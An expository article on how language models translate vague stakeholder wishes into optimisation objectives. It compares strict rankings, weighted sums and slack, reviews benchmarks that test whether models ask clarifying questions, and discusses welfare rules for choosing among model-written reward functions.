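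The rule produces some odd pairs. "We plan to rent a car" is a strong preference, but "we do not plan to rent a car" is a hard constraint. "Avoid night flights" rules out every night flight, while "we'd rather not fly at night" is only a weak preference. Goel and colleagues set all the labels themselves without asking travellers what they meant, so a system's score shows how often it agrees with the researchers' reading. A wheelchair user who says "the hotel should have a lift" would disagree with the official label.

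Language models may also interpret "should" more strictly than people do. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must" and "should" to everyday sentences that expressed no obligation, then asked several models, including GPT-4o, whether each sentence expressed one. On average, the models classified 86% of the sentences with "must" and 79% of those with "should" as obligations. In a separate comparison on a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o rated such sentences 4.90 on average, while people rated them 3.33.

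These models date from 2024 and the task involved no optimisation, so newer systems that write objective functions may do better. But the results are a reason to check whether a model has turned "should" into a hard constraint. People's ratings also varied far more than GPT-4o's (a variance of 1.84 against 0.10), which suggests no fixed rule for "should" would suit everyone.

The delivery manager's sentence fits the rule badly. Neither "mostly" nor "keep customers happy" is on the list, so the wish about customers would default to a weak preference. But in the travel problems, even a weak preference ranks ahead of cost. If the model writes the wish as "no late deliveries", the solver returns plan D at $16,000, even though the manager mostly wanted to save money. Travellers have some protection because their budget is always a hard constraint, but the manager named no budget.

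ASTOR's lexicographic form always puts the main goal last, so a model can rank cost first only by writing it as a preference with a target. With late deliveries as the main goal, the preference "cost at most $11,000" would give plan B, though the manager never mentioned that figure either.

### How often models recover a ranking

Goel and colleagues adapted 85 of SoftOR's other lexicographic problems from COMPASS, a benchmark in which the user picks one option from a list and all wishes are equally important. They wrote the remaining 75, called LexiBench, to test more elaborate rankings with up to five levels. The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and compared ASTOR with direct code generation, in which the model writes a solver program in one go, and with Chain-of-Experts, a 2024 system that makes seven calls to the language model for each problem.

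| Problems | Number | ASTOR | Chain-of-Experts | Direct code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 180 | 85.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% |
| COMPASS | 85 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| LexiBench | 75 | 92.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| All | 340 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 84.7% |

ASTOR solved 18 more problems than direct code generation, and 16 of those were travel problems. On LexiBench, which has the most demanding rankings, its lead was two problems out of 75.

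These scores measure how well a system carries out a ranking once it knows that the user wants one. They don't show that a model would choose a ranking when it should. For the travel and LexiBench problems, every system received instructions that a gain on a less important preference could not make up for a loss on a more important one, which is the definition of a lexicographic objective. The delivery manager hasn't said that the priorities work this way.

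Many of the problems also contain little to rank. All the wishes in a COMPASS problem have the same priority level. Only 95 of the travel problems contain any preferences. Of these, 16 contain strong preferences and 87 contain weak ones, so 8 contain both. Together with 60 LexiBench problems, that makes 68 out of 340 with more than one level of preference. In the rest, the only ordering a system may have to get right is that preferences come before cost.

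ASTOR did worse than direct code generation with a weaker model. On a sample of 45 SoftOR problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.7% with ASTOR and 44.4% with direct generation. With GPT-5, ASTOR led by 73.3% to 68.9%, a difference of two problems, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the two methods tied at 80.0%.

Flash Lite seems to struggle with expressing preferences in the grammar, rather than with the grammar's unfamiliarity. On 55 problems that had only hard constraints, the small model scored 78.2% with both methods. A firm that wants to run a cheap model should test for this difficulty before adopting ASTOR.

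### Preferences that become hard constraints

In the travel problems, ASTOR mistakenly turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints and 5 of 116 hard constraints into preferences. In 11 of the 17 cases, the extra strictness did no harm. The preferences already rank ahead of cost, so the solver satisfies each one whenever it can. A mistaken hard constraint changes the result only if the preference conflicts with something at least as important.

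Suppose the delivery manager would like at most 15 late deliveries. The solver returns plan E whether the model writes this as a hard constraint or as the top-ranked preference. But if a snowstorm then makes 20 late deliveries unavoidable, the version with the hard constraint returns no plan.

The version with the preference returns a plan, but the plan may not be a good one. ASTOR's lexicographic form counts only whether a plan breaks a preference, so 20 late deliveries count the same as 60, and the solver picks the cheapest plan.

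A LexiBench problem shows the same effect. A user has 29 crew-days to divide among erosion control, wetland repair, native planting and trail improvement, and each must get at least one day. The user's top priority is to give erosion control and wetland repair at least 21 days combined. The three lower priorities are to use all 29 days, to give planting at least 10 and to give trails at least 10.

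Once 21 days have gone to the top wish, neither planting nor trails can reach 10, and getting close to 10 adds nothing to the objective. The solver assigned 26 days to wetland repair and one to each of the others, which counts as correct on the benchmark. Giving planting and trails four days each would have scored the same, and most people with those wishes would surely prefer it.

Checking only the final value will often miss a preference that has become a hard constraint. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine thousands of formulations written by language models. For some models, up to 31.1% of the formulations that reached the correct value still contained a structural error. A company that tests its formulation on a normal day and then reuses it every morning may not discover the mistake until conditions change, such as when it snows.

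Some of ASTOR's other errors came from the wording of the requests. In one request, the top wish was "the one thing we will not trade", and ASTOR made it a hard constraint. Goel and colleagues count this as a mistake, though many human readers would do the same. In another, the user ranked two wishes by saying which one they would sooner do without, and ASTOR reversed their order.

The most common error on LexiBench was to turn a ranking back into a weighted sum. One request for a laptop listed five equally important wishes, followed by "the cheaper one wins", which makes price a tie-breaker. ASTOR kept all five wishes but added them to the price, and it chose a laptop that satisfied three wishes when one that satisfied four was available. If each broken wish adds 1 to the objective and the price is in dollars, saving $2 outweighs a broken wish. In five of its six LexiBench errors, ASTOR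 combined preferences with cost in this way, despite the instructions.

### Hard and soft labels from users

Users could also apply the labels themselves. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool that grew out of an earlier system, in which sliders controlled how strictly the system enforced each rule. Users found it hard to choose a value or to work out what a value did. U-Define replaces the slider with two categories, hard and soft, and users type their rules in ordinary language.

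GPT-4 then drafts three plans. A model checker, a program that tests whether a plan obeys formal rules, lists the hard rules each plan breaks. A separate language model gives each plan one to five stars for how well it follows the soft rules. U-Define doesn't use a solver to optimise the plans, so it can't show whether the labels lead to a good objective function, but it does show how people use the labels.

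Twelve people each planned a family trip, a wedding or a dinner party. They tried four versions of the tool in random order: one with both hard and soft rules, one with only soft rules, one with only hard rules and one with neither. They rated the version with both as more useful (p = 0.0003) and more satisfying (p = 0.0052) than the version with neither, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. They also rated it as more useful and more satisfying than the version with only hard rules.

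The comparison with soft rules alone was less clear. People made fewer corrections when they had both categories (p = 0.0176), but their ratings didn't differ significantly. Lee and colleagues didn't test the categories against a slider, so the argument that labels work better than numbers relies on the trouble people had with the earlier system and on other research.

Five of the twelve changed wishes from soft to hard after a plan failed to satisfy them. This is a reasonable way to try to make the tool act on a wish, but the hard label then no longer separates true requirements from wishes that an earlier plan failed to satisfy. A dispatcher who did this with a wish for no late deliveries would get plan D, which costs $6,000 more than the cheapest plan.

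Lee and colleagues also watched six professionals, including an accountant and a construction superintendent, use U-Define on their own work. The professionals relied mainly on hard rules, such as budgets and deadlines. They found soft rules harder to put into words and often left that category empty, so the labels recorded their requirements better than their preferences.

A full list of soft rules doesn't show which one should give way. For example, no plan satisfies both "at most 15 late deliveries" and "at most $12,000", so marking both as soft doesn't help a manager choose between B and E. Lee and colleagues suggest that future systems could let users sort rules into high, medium and low priority, which would settle the conflict by ranking the two goals.

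### The price inside a ranking

Ranking cost first gives plan A, and would still do so if another plan cost $10,001 and had no late deliveries. Ranking lateness first gives plan D, even if D cost $100,000. At that price, the firm would be paying an extra $17,400 for each of the five late deliveries that D avoids compared with plan C.

So a strict ranking does contain an extreme exchange rate. Avoiding a late delivery is worth practically nothing if cost ranks first, and more than any sum the firm could save if lateness does. Supporters are right that the model has to invent less when it writes a ranking. But the resulting plan assumes that no gain on the lower-ranked goal can make up for the slightest loss on the higher-ranked one. That is a much stronger claim than "avoiding a late delivery is worth about $100", and a manager who writes "mostly" probably doesn't believe it.

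The usual remedy is to allow some slack on the top-ranked goal. With cost first and 10% slack, the solver can spend up to $11,000 and returns plan B, a sensible reading of the manager's sentence. Other amounts of slack give every other plan on the list:

| Slack on cost | Plan |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | A |
| 10% to just under 25% | B |
| 25% to just under 30% | E |
| 30% to just under 60% | C |
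| 60% or more | D |

With slack, the ranking can even select plan E, which no weighted sum can. But someone has to choose the percentage, and choosing between 10% and 30% means deciding whether 15 fewer late deliveries are worth $2,000. The manager has specified neither the percentage nor that trade-off.

Slack can also produce strange trade-offs, because the solver accepts any cost increase up to the limit for even a small improvement, but none beyond it. Suppose the slack is 20%, so the limit is $12,000, and the solver returns plan B, with 20 late deliveries. If we add a plan that costs $11,900 and has 19, the solver switches to it, avoiding one late delivery for an extra $900. It still rejects plan E, which would avoid eight for $1,500 more than plan B, because plan E is over the limit.

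The effect of percentage slack also depends on what the code counts as cost. Suppose the firm adds the $90,000 it pays to run its depot to the cost of every plan. A weighted sum would give the same answer as before, but 10% slack now allows an extra $10,000, and the solver returns plan D. With lateness ranked first, percentage slack has no effect, because the best plan has no late deliveries and 10% of zero is zero. The modeller would have to allow a number of late deliveries instead, and allowing five gives plan C.

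None of this matters much if the slack comes from a real limit. If a manager has $12,000 to spend, "stay within $12,000, then minimise late deliveries" expresses the priority exactly. It's a problem when the model chooses the 10% itself, because a round percentage can look like a technical setting even though it determines how many customers get late deliveries.

### Weights large enough to imitate a ranking

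A weighted sum can produce the same plan as a strict ranking if the top goal's weight is large enough. In the delivery problem, any price above $600 per late delivery gives plan D. A modeller who doesn't know the breakpoints in advance can use a safe rule:

weight on a goal > (sum of weight × range over all lower goals) ÷ smallest step in this goal

Cost can vary by at most $6,000, and the number of late deliveries can't change by less than one, so any penalty above $6,000 per late delivery guarantees that lateness comes first. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* also computes a weight large enough to protect its top goal, then adds 1 to make the ranking strict. Doing the same here gives $6,001.

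The weights grow quickly with more levels. Suppose drivers' overtime ranks between lateness and cost and can vary by up to 50 whole hours. Each hour of overtime then needs a weight of 6,001. Together, overtime and cost can change the objective by 6,001 × 50 + 6,000 = 306,050, so each late delivery needs a weight of 306,051.

A common shortcut uses powers of one large number. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard weights for m goals, in order of rank, as

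wᵢ = B^(m−i)

The lowest goal has a weight of 1, and each higher goal has B times the weight of the one below it. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) states the long-known result that, for linear programs, this weighted sum has the same optimal solutions as the ranking if B is large enough. How large B must be depends on the problem. The 2018 paper set B to 2, which was enough for the scheduling problems that its solver finished in time. In the delivery problem, setting B to 2 would make a late delivery cost $2, and the solver would return plan A even though lateness ranks first.

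*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) expresses the condition geometrically. In terms of the sliding ruler, the weights give the same result as the ranking if and only if they set the ruler at an angle that lets it rest on the top-ranked plan. Sometimes no finite weight does this. Suppose that each minute of delay saves the firm $10 and that the objective includes a penalty of w times the square of the delay. The solver then picks a delay of 5 ÷ w minutes, which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

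Very large weights also cause numerical trouble. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) constructs matching problems with n goals in which one efficient solution needs its largest weight to be at least (n − 1)^(n − 1) times its smallest, or about 387 million times for ten goals. The paper also warns that excessively large weights can lead a solver to exploit its tolerance, the small error it allows in each constraint. If the tolerance is a millionth of a late delivery, that error is worth about 31 cents at a weight of 306,051 but $387 at a weight of 387 million, enough to affect the choice of plan.

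Running the solver once for each priority level, as Gurobi does, makes such weights unnecessary. A firm with a true ranking should use this method. A manager who would accept a few late deliveries to save a certain amount of money doesn't have a strict ranking, and the language model can get that amount only from the manager.

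## Asking the stakeholder before building the model

If only the manager knows how much a late delivery matters, it makes sense to ask before writing any code. A human consultant would ask, both to get a number and because some missing details change the kind of problem the solver receives. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, give the example of a courier who may or may not have to return to the starting point. A language model that assumes a return trip adds a constraint to every route. The code still runs and the routes look sensible, so the user may never notice the assumption.

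The delivery manager's request is similarly ambiguous, because "keep customers happy" could refer to a limit in a contract or to a general wish. The manager can probably say which it is in one sentence, without knowing how much customer happiness is worth relative to other goals.

The alternative is to train models to fill gaps the way most people would. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) points out that this fails users whose intentions differ from the average. A firm that delivers insulin may be willing to pay far more than a typical courier to avoid lateness, but if its manager doesn't mention the insulin, the model can only find this out by asking.

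### A test with withheld facts

Ge and colleagues built OR-Clarify, a benchmark that tests whether a language model gets the facts it needs before it builds an optimisation model. They split complete descriptions of optimisation tasks into single facts. They kept the business setting and the numbers visible, but facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions were eligible for hiding unless the visible text already settled them. For example, 15,000 available production hours is plainly an upper limit, but a demand for 1,000 units is less clear because the factory might be allowed to deliver some late. A program hid about half of the eligible facts at random, which produced 100 cases with 178 hidden facts.

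The model under test reads the shortened description and has up to 20 turns to ask questions. Another language model plays the user. It is given the hidden facts but answers only what it is asked. Once the tested model says it is ready to build, a judge reads the transcript. A hidden fact counts as recovered only if the model asked about it specifically or offered an assumption for the user to check. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" earns no credit. The main score is the share of runs in which the model recovered every important fact. It covers 94 cases because the other six had only minor facts hidden.

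The judge also marks a run as premature if the model stopped asking too soon, and it counts silent assumptions, which are missing facts that the model fills in and treats as settled without asking. An unconfirmed assumption counts as silent even if the model states it in its summary, for example by writing that all routes return to the depot. A point that the model lists as unresolved doesn't count.

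Leading models did poorly without extra help. With multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 recovered every important fact in 45% of runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, at 58%, but still made an average of 0.46 silent assumptions per run.

### Keeping a list of gaps

Ge and colleagues also proposed InterOPT, which separates finding gaps from choosing questions. At each turn, the model first searches the description and the conversation for six kinds of missing facts that could change the mathematics, including trade-offs between goals and rules that might be hard or soft. It adds at most three new gaps to a running list, then either signals that it is ready or drafts three questions, each tied to a gap on the list. In another call, the model picks one question, giving priority to those that could change the objective.

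They compared InterOPT with simpler methods, using DeepSeek V4 Pro throughout. Some add a reviewer that can reject the model's decision to stop asking questions. Three of the open-ended methods adapt earlier systems. One uses the interview stage from ORPilot, a tool for building optimisation models, and another follows GATE, a general method for asking informative questions. The third uses the dialogue rules that Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) wrote for a school-scheduling assistant in *Let's Have a Conversation*, but not the assistant's solver.

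| Type of question | Method | Runs with every important fact | Runs with every fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Plain questions | 47.2% | 42.6% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open-ended | Plain questions and reviewer | 49.4% | 45.2% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| Open-ended | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 54.6% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Open-ended | School-scheduling rules | 48.9% | 45.8% | 0.64 | 3.8 |
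| Open-ended | GATE | 56.0% | 52.8% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| Open-ended | InterOPT | 53.8% | 49.2% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Choice | Three options | 44.7% | 41.4% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Choice | Three options or own answer | 50.6% | 47.4% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Choice | Same, with reviewer | 51.7% | 47.6% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| Choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 63.8% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT was clearly the best method for multiple-choice questions, though it asked about four times as many as the simpler versions did. With open-ended questions, the ORPilot interview recovered more facts and made half as many silent assumptions. InterOPT's main problem there was stopping too soon, which the judge found in 203 of 500 runs. The list doesn't prevent this, because the program lets the model stop while gaps remain and marks a gap as asked even if the answer was no help.

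Ge and colleagues removed the second stage, so that open-ended questions came straight from the gap search. The model then asked 9.5 questions per run and silent assumptions fell to 0.25, but the share of runs with every important fact also fell slightly, to 50.6%. A model can therefore make fewer assumptions without learning more, for instance by leaving a point open.

OR-Clarify provides little evidence about weights because the numbers stay visible. One fact it may hide is whether unmet demand carries a penalty at all. A model that asks about this will get the form of the objective right, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would ask how large the penalty should be.

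### Questions about missing numbers

Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) removed numbers from problem descriptions in *SAILOR*. In one problem, a food factory pays a penalty for each kilogram it delivers late, 0.5 yuan for one food and 0.6 yuan for another. The shortened description leaves out the second penalty, along with wages, working hours and production rates.

SAILOR first has a language model write the solver code and list the numbers it had to invent. An ordinary program then goes through every number in the code and marks it as known if it appears in the user's text and as guessed if it doesn't. Each guess gets a wide range, from a hundredth of its value to a hundred times its value. The program tries different values across the range, runs the solver again and measures the effect. It ranks the possible questions by

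priority = expected fall in uncertainty × (0.5 + 0.5 × importance)

where importance runs from 0 to 1 and combines four measures, such as how far the objective moves. After each answer, the program replaces the guess in the code and solves the problem again. It can ask up to 30 questions.

In the delivery problem, a guess of $100 per late delivery would get a range of $1 to $10,000. Across that range, the best total varies from $10,040 to $16,000, so the price would rank as important. That ranking is right here because the best plan changes from A to D. But the total also rises with the price while the plan stays the same, so for a weight it would be more useful to check whether the range contains a breakpoint, where the best plan changes.

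Sadeghi and colleagues tested SAILOR on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, with a simulated user that had access to the hidden numbers. An answer counted as exact if its objective value was within 0.01% of the correct one.

| Benchmark | Exact without questions | Exact with SAILOR | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
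| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

A test that removes numbers and then gives them back should produce large gains. Still, the results show that the program can usually find the gaps and put each answer in the right place. Part of the gain may also come from an optional step in which the model revises its remaining guesses after an answer.

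Ranking questions by their effect on the solution made no clear difference. Average agreement across the seven benchmarks was 66.4% with ranking and 66.1% without it. Sadeghi and colleagues had hidden the numbers with the largest effects, which should have favoured ranking. But the system asked few questions and had a budget of 30, so it could usually ask about everything, and the order hardly mattered. A manager who will answer only two questions would be a better test. The researchers now leave ranking off by default because it requires extra solver runs.

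The quality of the first translation mattered much more. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5.3-Codex, agreement on IndustryOR fell from 64.3% to 9.5%. Correct numbers don't help much if the model has the wrong constraints. If the code has no term for customers, SAILOR has no number to flag, so it won't ask about them.

### Asking with a plan on the table

OR-Clarify and SAILOR assume users can state a missing fact when asked. Drossman and colleagues allow for people who discover what matters to them when they see a proposal. Their problem comes from a real project to change school start times in San Francisco. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt in Boston to stakeholders feeling excluded, which is another reason to ask people.

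The simplified version has ten schools that can each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. A language model plays a parent, principal or official with a private table of points. One simulated parent gives 0.252 points to the earliest possible start at a particular school, 0.416 to keeping the average change across the district below 11.5 minutes, and 0.332 to having fewer than 2,500 pupils start at the same time. The highest achievable score is 0.748, the sum of the last two. That score requires the parent's school to start at 9:30, so an assistant that fixed it at 7:50 as the parent asked would miss the best timetable.

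Drossman and colleagues ran the same assistant with 436 simulated stakeholders:

| Exchange | Found a best timetable | Average share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message, with instructions to share everything | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

In the middle row, the stakeholders tried to say everything in a single message, so they were not saving information for later ones. That message still did much worse than a conversation, which took 6.5 turns on average.

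Some of the gain probably comes from more attempts. Drossman and colleagues counted the best timetable from any point in each conversation, and each simulated stakeholder had a tool that showed when a timetable had reached the highest possible score. A real parent has no such tool and might settle for the first tolerable option.

The amount of feedback mattered too. Stakeholders who spoke precisely and received a breakdown of each score found a best timetable 76% of the time, compared with 44% for those who spoke vaguely and learned only whether a timetable was the best possible.

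Conversation alone wasn't enough, since a general chatbot with no briefing on the problem had longer conversations but succeeded only 31% of the time. A stakeholder's approval also doesn't always mean that the model is right. In one exchange, an assistant that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed, apparently without seeing that this broke the basic rule of the problem.

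### A manager without a number

None of these experiments included a real stakeholder. The simulated users in OR-Clarify and SAILOR have a definite answer to every important question, and the stakeholders in Drossman and colleagues' experiments have a table of points. A real delivery manager may have no idea what a late delivery is worth.

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with less helpful users. The researchers inserted errors into problem descriptions, and 323 of the 414 test descriptions then lacked the information needed to correct them. For each of these, simulated users gave complete, partial, uncertain, wrong, conflicting or no information. A system built on GPT-5.5 repaired between 89% and 92% of the descriptions in every condition except the one where users gave no information, with an average of 1.8 user turns.

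These results are encouraging for facts such as budgets and capacities, which have a correct figure that a second question may uncover. If the user has no information, the system refers the problem to a person, who may be able to look up the figure. Referral doesn't help when the missing item is the manager's own view of customers, because the manager is the person to ask.

A manager might also make up a number to end the conversation. SAILOR treats every answer as exact and reduces its uncertainty to practically zero, so a price of $100 that the manager invented on the spot would have the same standing as the capacity of a van. The model has then made no silent assumption, but the weight is still a guess. (Whether the manager had any trade-off in mind before the question is a separate issue.)

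### Questions a manager can answer

A model can ask the manager a question that is easier than naming a price, such as whether they would spend $2,000 more to cut late deliveries from 20 to 5. A yes implies a price above $133 per late delivery, and a no implies a lower one. After a yes, the model asks whether eliminating the last five is worth another $3,000. After a no, it asks whether going from 40 to 20 is worth $1,000. The two answers are enough to choose among A, B, C and D.

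The order of the questions matters. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that, if all n candidate solutions are equally likely, the information to expect from a question is

log₂ n − (1 ÷ n) × Σ nₐ log₂ nₐ

where nₐ is the number of candidates that remain after answer a. Starting with the choice between B and C splits the four plans into two pairs and yields 1 bit. Starting with A and B separates one plan from the other three and yields 0.81 bits. Asking the user to pick from a complete list would yield more, but Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few options because a long list is hard work.

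Finding the price itself would take many more questions than the two needed to find the plan. It takes ten above-or-below questions to narrow a range of $1 to $10,000 to one about $10 wide. SAILOR's tests don't reflect this difference, because the simulated user gave the exact value even when asked only whether it was above or below a threshold. Its averages of 1.4 to 5.7 questions are therefore probably too low for people who can give only rough answers.

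The manager may only need to give a range. If the manager says that a late delivery costs the firm between $150 and $500, plan C is best at every cost in that range, and no further questions are needed. A range of $100 to $300 includes the breakpoint at $133, where the best plan changes, so the manager would have to answer one more question.

Questions with fixed options can leave out the right answer. In Ge and colleagues' test, none of the three suggested answers fitted in 132 of 1,129 exchanges (about 12%), so users need a way to give their own. No answer to the questions about prices can lead to plan E, so the model should first ask whether the firm has promised anyone a maximum number of late deliveries. Managers are more likely to know about such a promise than to know an exchange rate.

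Even when asked these questions, a manager may be unsure about the extra $2,000 or give a different answer next week. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their mathematics. It still seems easier to judge $2,000 and 15 late deliveries than to name a price, though an experiment with real managers would have to confirm it.

### When a question is worth asking

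Questions take up the stakeholder's time. In the multiple-choice version of OR-Clarify, InterOPT asked nearly eight more questions per run than the basic method with an own-answer option. Over 100 requests, it would ask about 770 more questions and recover every hidden fact in 16 more cases. Many firms wouldn't accept that for routine requests, but they might for a model they will run every morning for a year.

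The value of a question also depends on what the answer could change. Suppose the model thinks that prices of $100 and $200 per late delivery are equally likely. The totals, with lateness counted at each price, are:

| Plan | p = $100 | p = $200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $13,000 | $15,000 | $14,000 |
| C | $13,500 | $14,000 | $13,750 |

If the language model doesn't ask, its best choice is C, at an average cost of $13,750. If it asks first, it can choose B when the price is $100 and C when it is $200, for an average cost of $13,500. The answer is worth $250 a day, far more than a minute of the manager's time. If the two possible prices were $150 and $500, C would be best at both, so the answer would be worth nothing.

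A system that asks questions only when necessary must reliably recognize when one is needed. She et al. used a language model to decide whether each description contained enough information to correct its errors. The model let 94 of the 414 descriptions through without a question, although 37 of those needed one, and it selected 34 others for questions they didn't need. From saved results, She et al. estimate that asking in the cases the model selected would raise the share of correct solutions from 47% to 73%, compared with 77% if the model had selected cases without mistakes.

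For a trade-off between goals, halving and doubling the assumed price can also help decide whether to ask the manager. If the plan stays the same, the language model can proceed and state the price it used. If the plan changes, it should tell the manager. The firm can save the manager's answer and ask again only when costs or routes change enough to move the breakpoints. But if the manager compares B with C and can't say which is better, more questions about the price are unlikely to help.

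## Leaving the choice among trade-offs outside the model

A manager who can't say how much a late delivery should count against a plan may still be able to pick a plan from a short list. An organisation with many stakeholders may prefer to agree on a rule for choosing before anyone sees who gains from which plan. In both cases, the language model only proposes objectives or plans, and a person's judgement or the agreed rule determines the choice.

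A language model can write 20 objectives in minutes, and a simulation can estimate what each would do, but this doesn't give the model authority to decide whether poor patients or elderly patients should get a health worker's time. A rule such as "choose the plan whose worst-off group gains most" can settle that choice outside the model. The rule is short enough to publish, and anyone with the same scores can check that the program followed it.

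### Sharing out phone calls

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system of this kind, the Social Choice Language Model, designed for ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers health information in weekly automated voice messages. Health workers can phone only a limited number of women each week to encourage them to keep listening. A planning program treats each woman as either engaged or not, estimates how much a call would help, and draws up the call list.

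A reward function sets how much each engaged woman counts. By default, they all count equally. If a health worker asks to prioritise low-income women and older women, a new function might give both groups extra weight. The number of calls stays the same, so a function that strongly favours low-income women can leave older women with fewer calls than before.

In an earlier system, the Decision-Language Model, the language model both wrote the candidate reward functions and chose among them. Verma and colleagues found that its choice sometimes heavily favoured one of the two groups. In many other cases, another candidate was at least as good for both groups as the one it chose, and better for one of them.

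Their own system starts the same way. Google's Gemini Pro writes four reward functions in Python, and a simulation estimates how much engagement each would produce across age, income and education groups. Gemini picks the function that seems to fit the request best and uses it as the starting point for another four. After five rounds there are 20 candidates.

A scorer then splits the request into separate wishes, such as "prioritise older women", and scores every candidate on each. In one version, Gemini writes a separate reward function for each wish, and a simulation measures how much better each candidate does on it than the default plan. Another version, which takes less computation, has Gemini rate each candidate from 1 to 5.

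The last component, the adjudicator, is an ordinary program. It combines each candidate's scores using a welfare function, a formula that turns the results for several groups into a single number, and returns the candidate with the highest total. The user chooses the welfare function. Verma and colleagues tested three, which can disagree even in a simple invented case:

| Candidate | Gain for low-income women | Gain for older women | Utilitarian (sum) | Nash (product) | Egalitarian (smallest) |
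|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 2% | **32** | 60 | 2 |
| Y | 18% | 10% | 28 | **180** | 10 |
| Z | 12% | 11% | 23 | 132 | **11** |

All three belong to one family, the generalised means:

M(s) = ((s₁^q + s₂^q + … + sₙ^q) ÷ n)^(1/q)

Here the s's are the scores on the n wishes, and q is at most 1. At q = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum of their scores. Lower values of q give more influence to the lowest scores. As q approaches zero, the ranking matches the one given by the product of the scores, and as q falls towards minus infinity, only the smallest score matters. The scores must be positive, because otherwise two losses of 10% would have the same product as two gains of 10%.

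### What the adjudicator achieved

Verma and colleagues tested 12 requests, each naming two groups, in simulated 12-week programmes with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. The women's characteristics and listening records came from ARMMAN, but the researchers simulated the effects of the calls because there was too little data on real effects. The table gives average changes in engagement compared with the default plan. "Older" and "low-income" refer only to the oldest age bracket and the lowest income bracket.

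| Who chose the reward function | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Same, with worked examples | 4.3% | −5.0% |
| Utilitarian rule, simulated scores | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Nash rule, simulated scores | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Egalitarian rule, simulated scores | 11.5% | 2.1% |
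| Utilitarian rule, Gemini's scores | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Nash rule, Gemini's scores | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Egalitarian rule, Gemini's scores | 8.2% | −1.6% |

With simulated scores, every rule clearly beat leaving the choice to Gemini. With Gemini's own ratings, much of the advantage disappeared, and the Nash rule did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures. How well an external rule works therefore depends on how accurate its scores are. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is between a and 1/a times its true value, the chosen candidate's welfare is at most a fraction 1 − a² below the best candidate's. For a = 0.9, that is a loss of up to 19%. This bound covers only the candidates that the model wrote, so it doesn't account for any better ones the model missed.

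The egalitarian rule protected the worse-off group no better on average than the utilitarian rule, and it reduced the total gain by about half. It did choose more balanced functions in individual cases. Anyone choosing a welfare function by name would still need to check how it affects the groups in their own data.

The results also depend on what "low" and "older" mean. If each covers the three most extreme brackets, the utilitarian rule's total falls from a gain of 21.5% to a loss of 3.4%. That is still better than the Decision-Language Model's 8.7% loss, but the health worker wouldn't have got what they asked for under that reading.

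The adjudicator achieved a stronger result when it was also asked to limit side effects. For example, prioritising low-income women can reduce engagement among well-educated women, whom the request never mentioned. Verma and colleagues therefore added a wish to keep the distribution of engagement unchanged for every characteristic the request didn't mention. Across 18 requests, including some that named only one group, this raised the adjudicator's total gain for the prioritised groups from 13.1% to 15.4% and lowered the measure of unintended shifts from 0.316 to 0.099. When the researchers added the same wish to the Decision-Language Model's prompt, its gain fell from 6.8% to about zero and the shifts barely changed.

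### The value choice in a welfare function

A critic can object that this only moves the value judgement. Adding up gains lets a large benefit to one group outweigh a small benefit to another, while the egalitarian rule ignores any improvement for groups above the lowest. A user who picks between these rules makes a moral choice, perhaps without realising it.

The result also depends on how the wishes are listed, because the utilitarian rule counts each one equally. A user who asks for priority for older women and for women over 40 counts much the same group twice. Users can weight the wishes differently, but then someone has to supply numbers again.

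Scaling also causes problems here. Verma and colleagues measure a prioritised group's gain as a fraction, so a 20% gain adds 0.2 to the utilitarian total. But they rescale side-effect scores to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates, so the best and worst candidates always differ by 1, however small the real difference.

Supporters can accept all this and still prefer a declared rule, because people can see it and argue about it. Once the 20 candidates have scores, running all three rules takes almost no time. The user has to settle the moral question only if the rules pick different candidates, and can then compare those candidates to see how each would affect each group.

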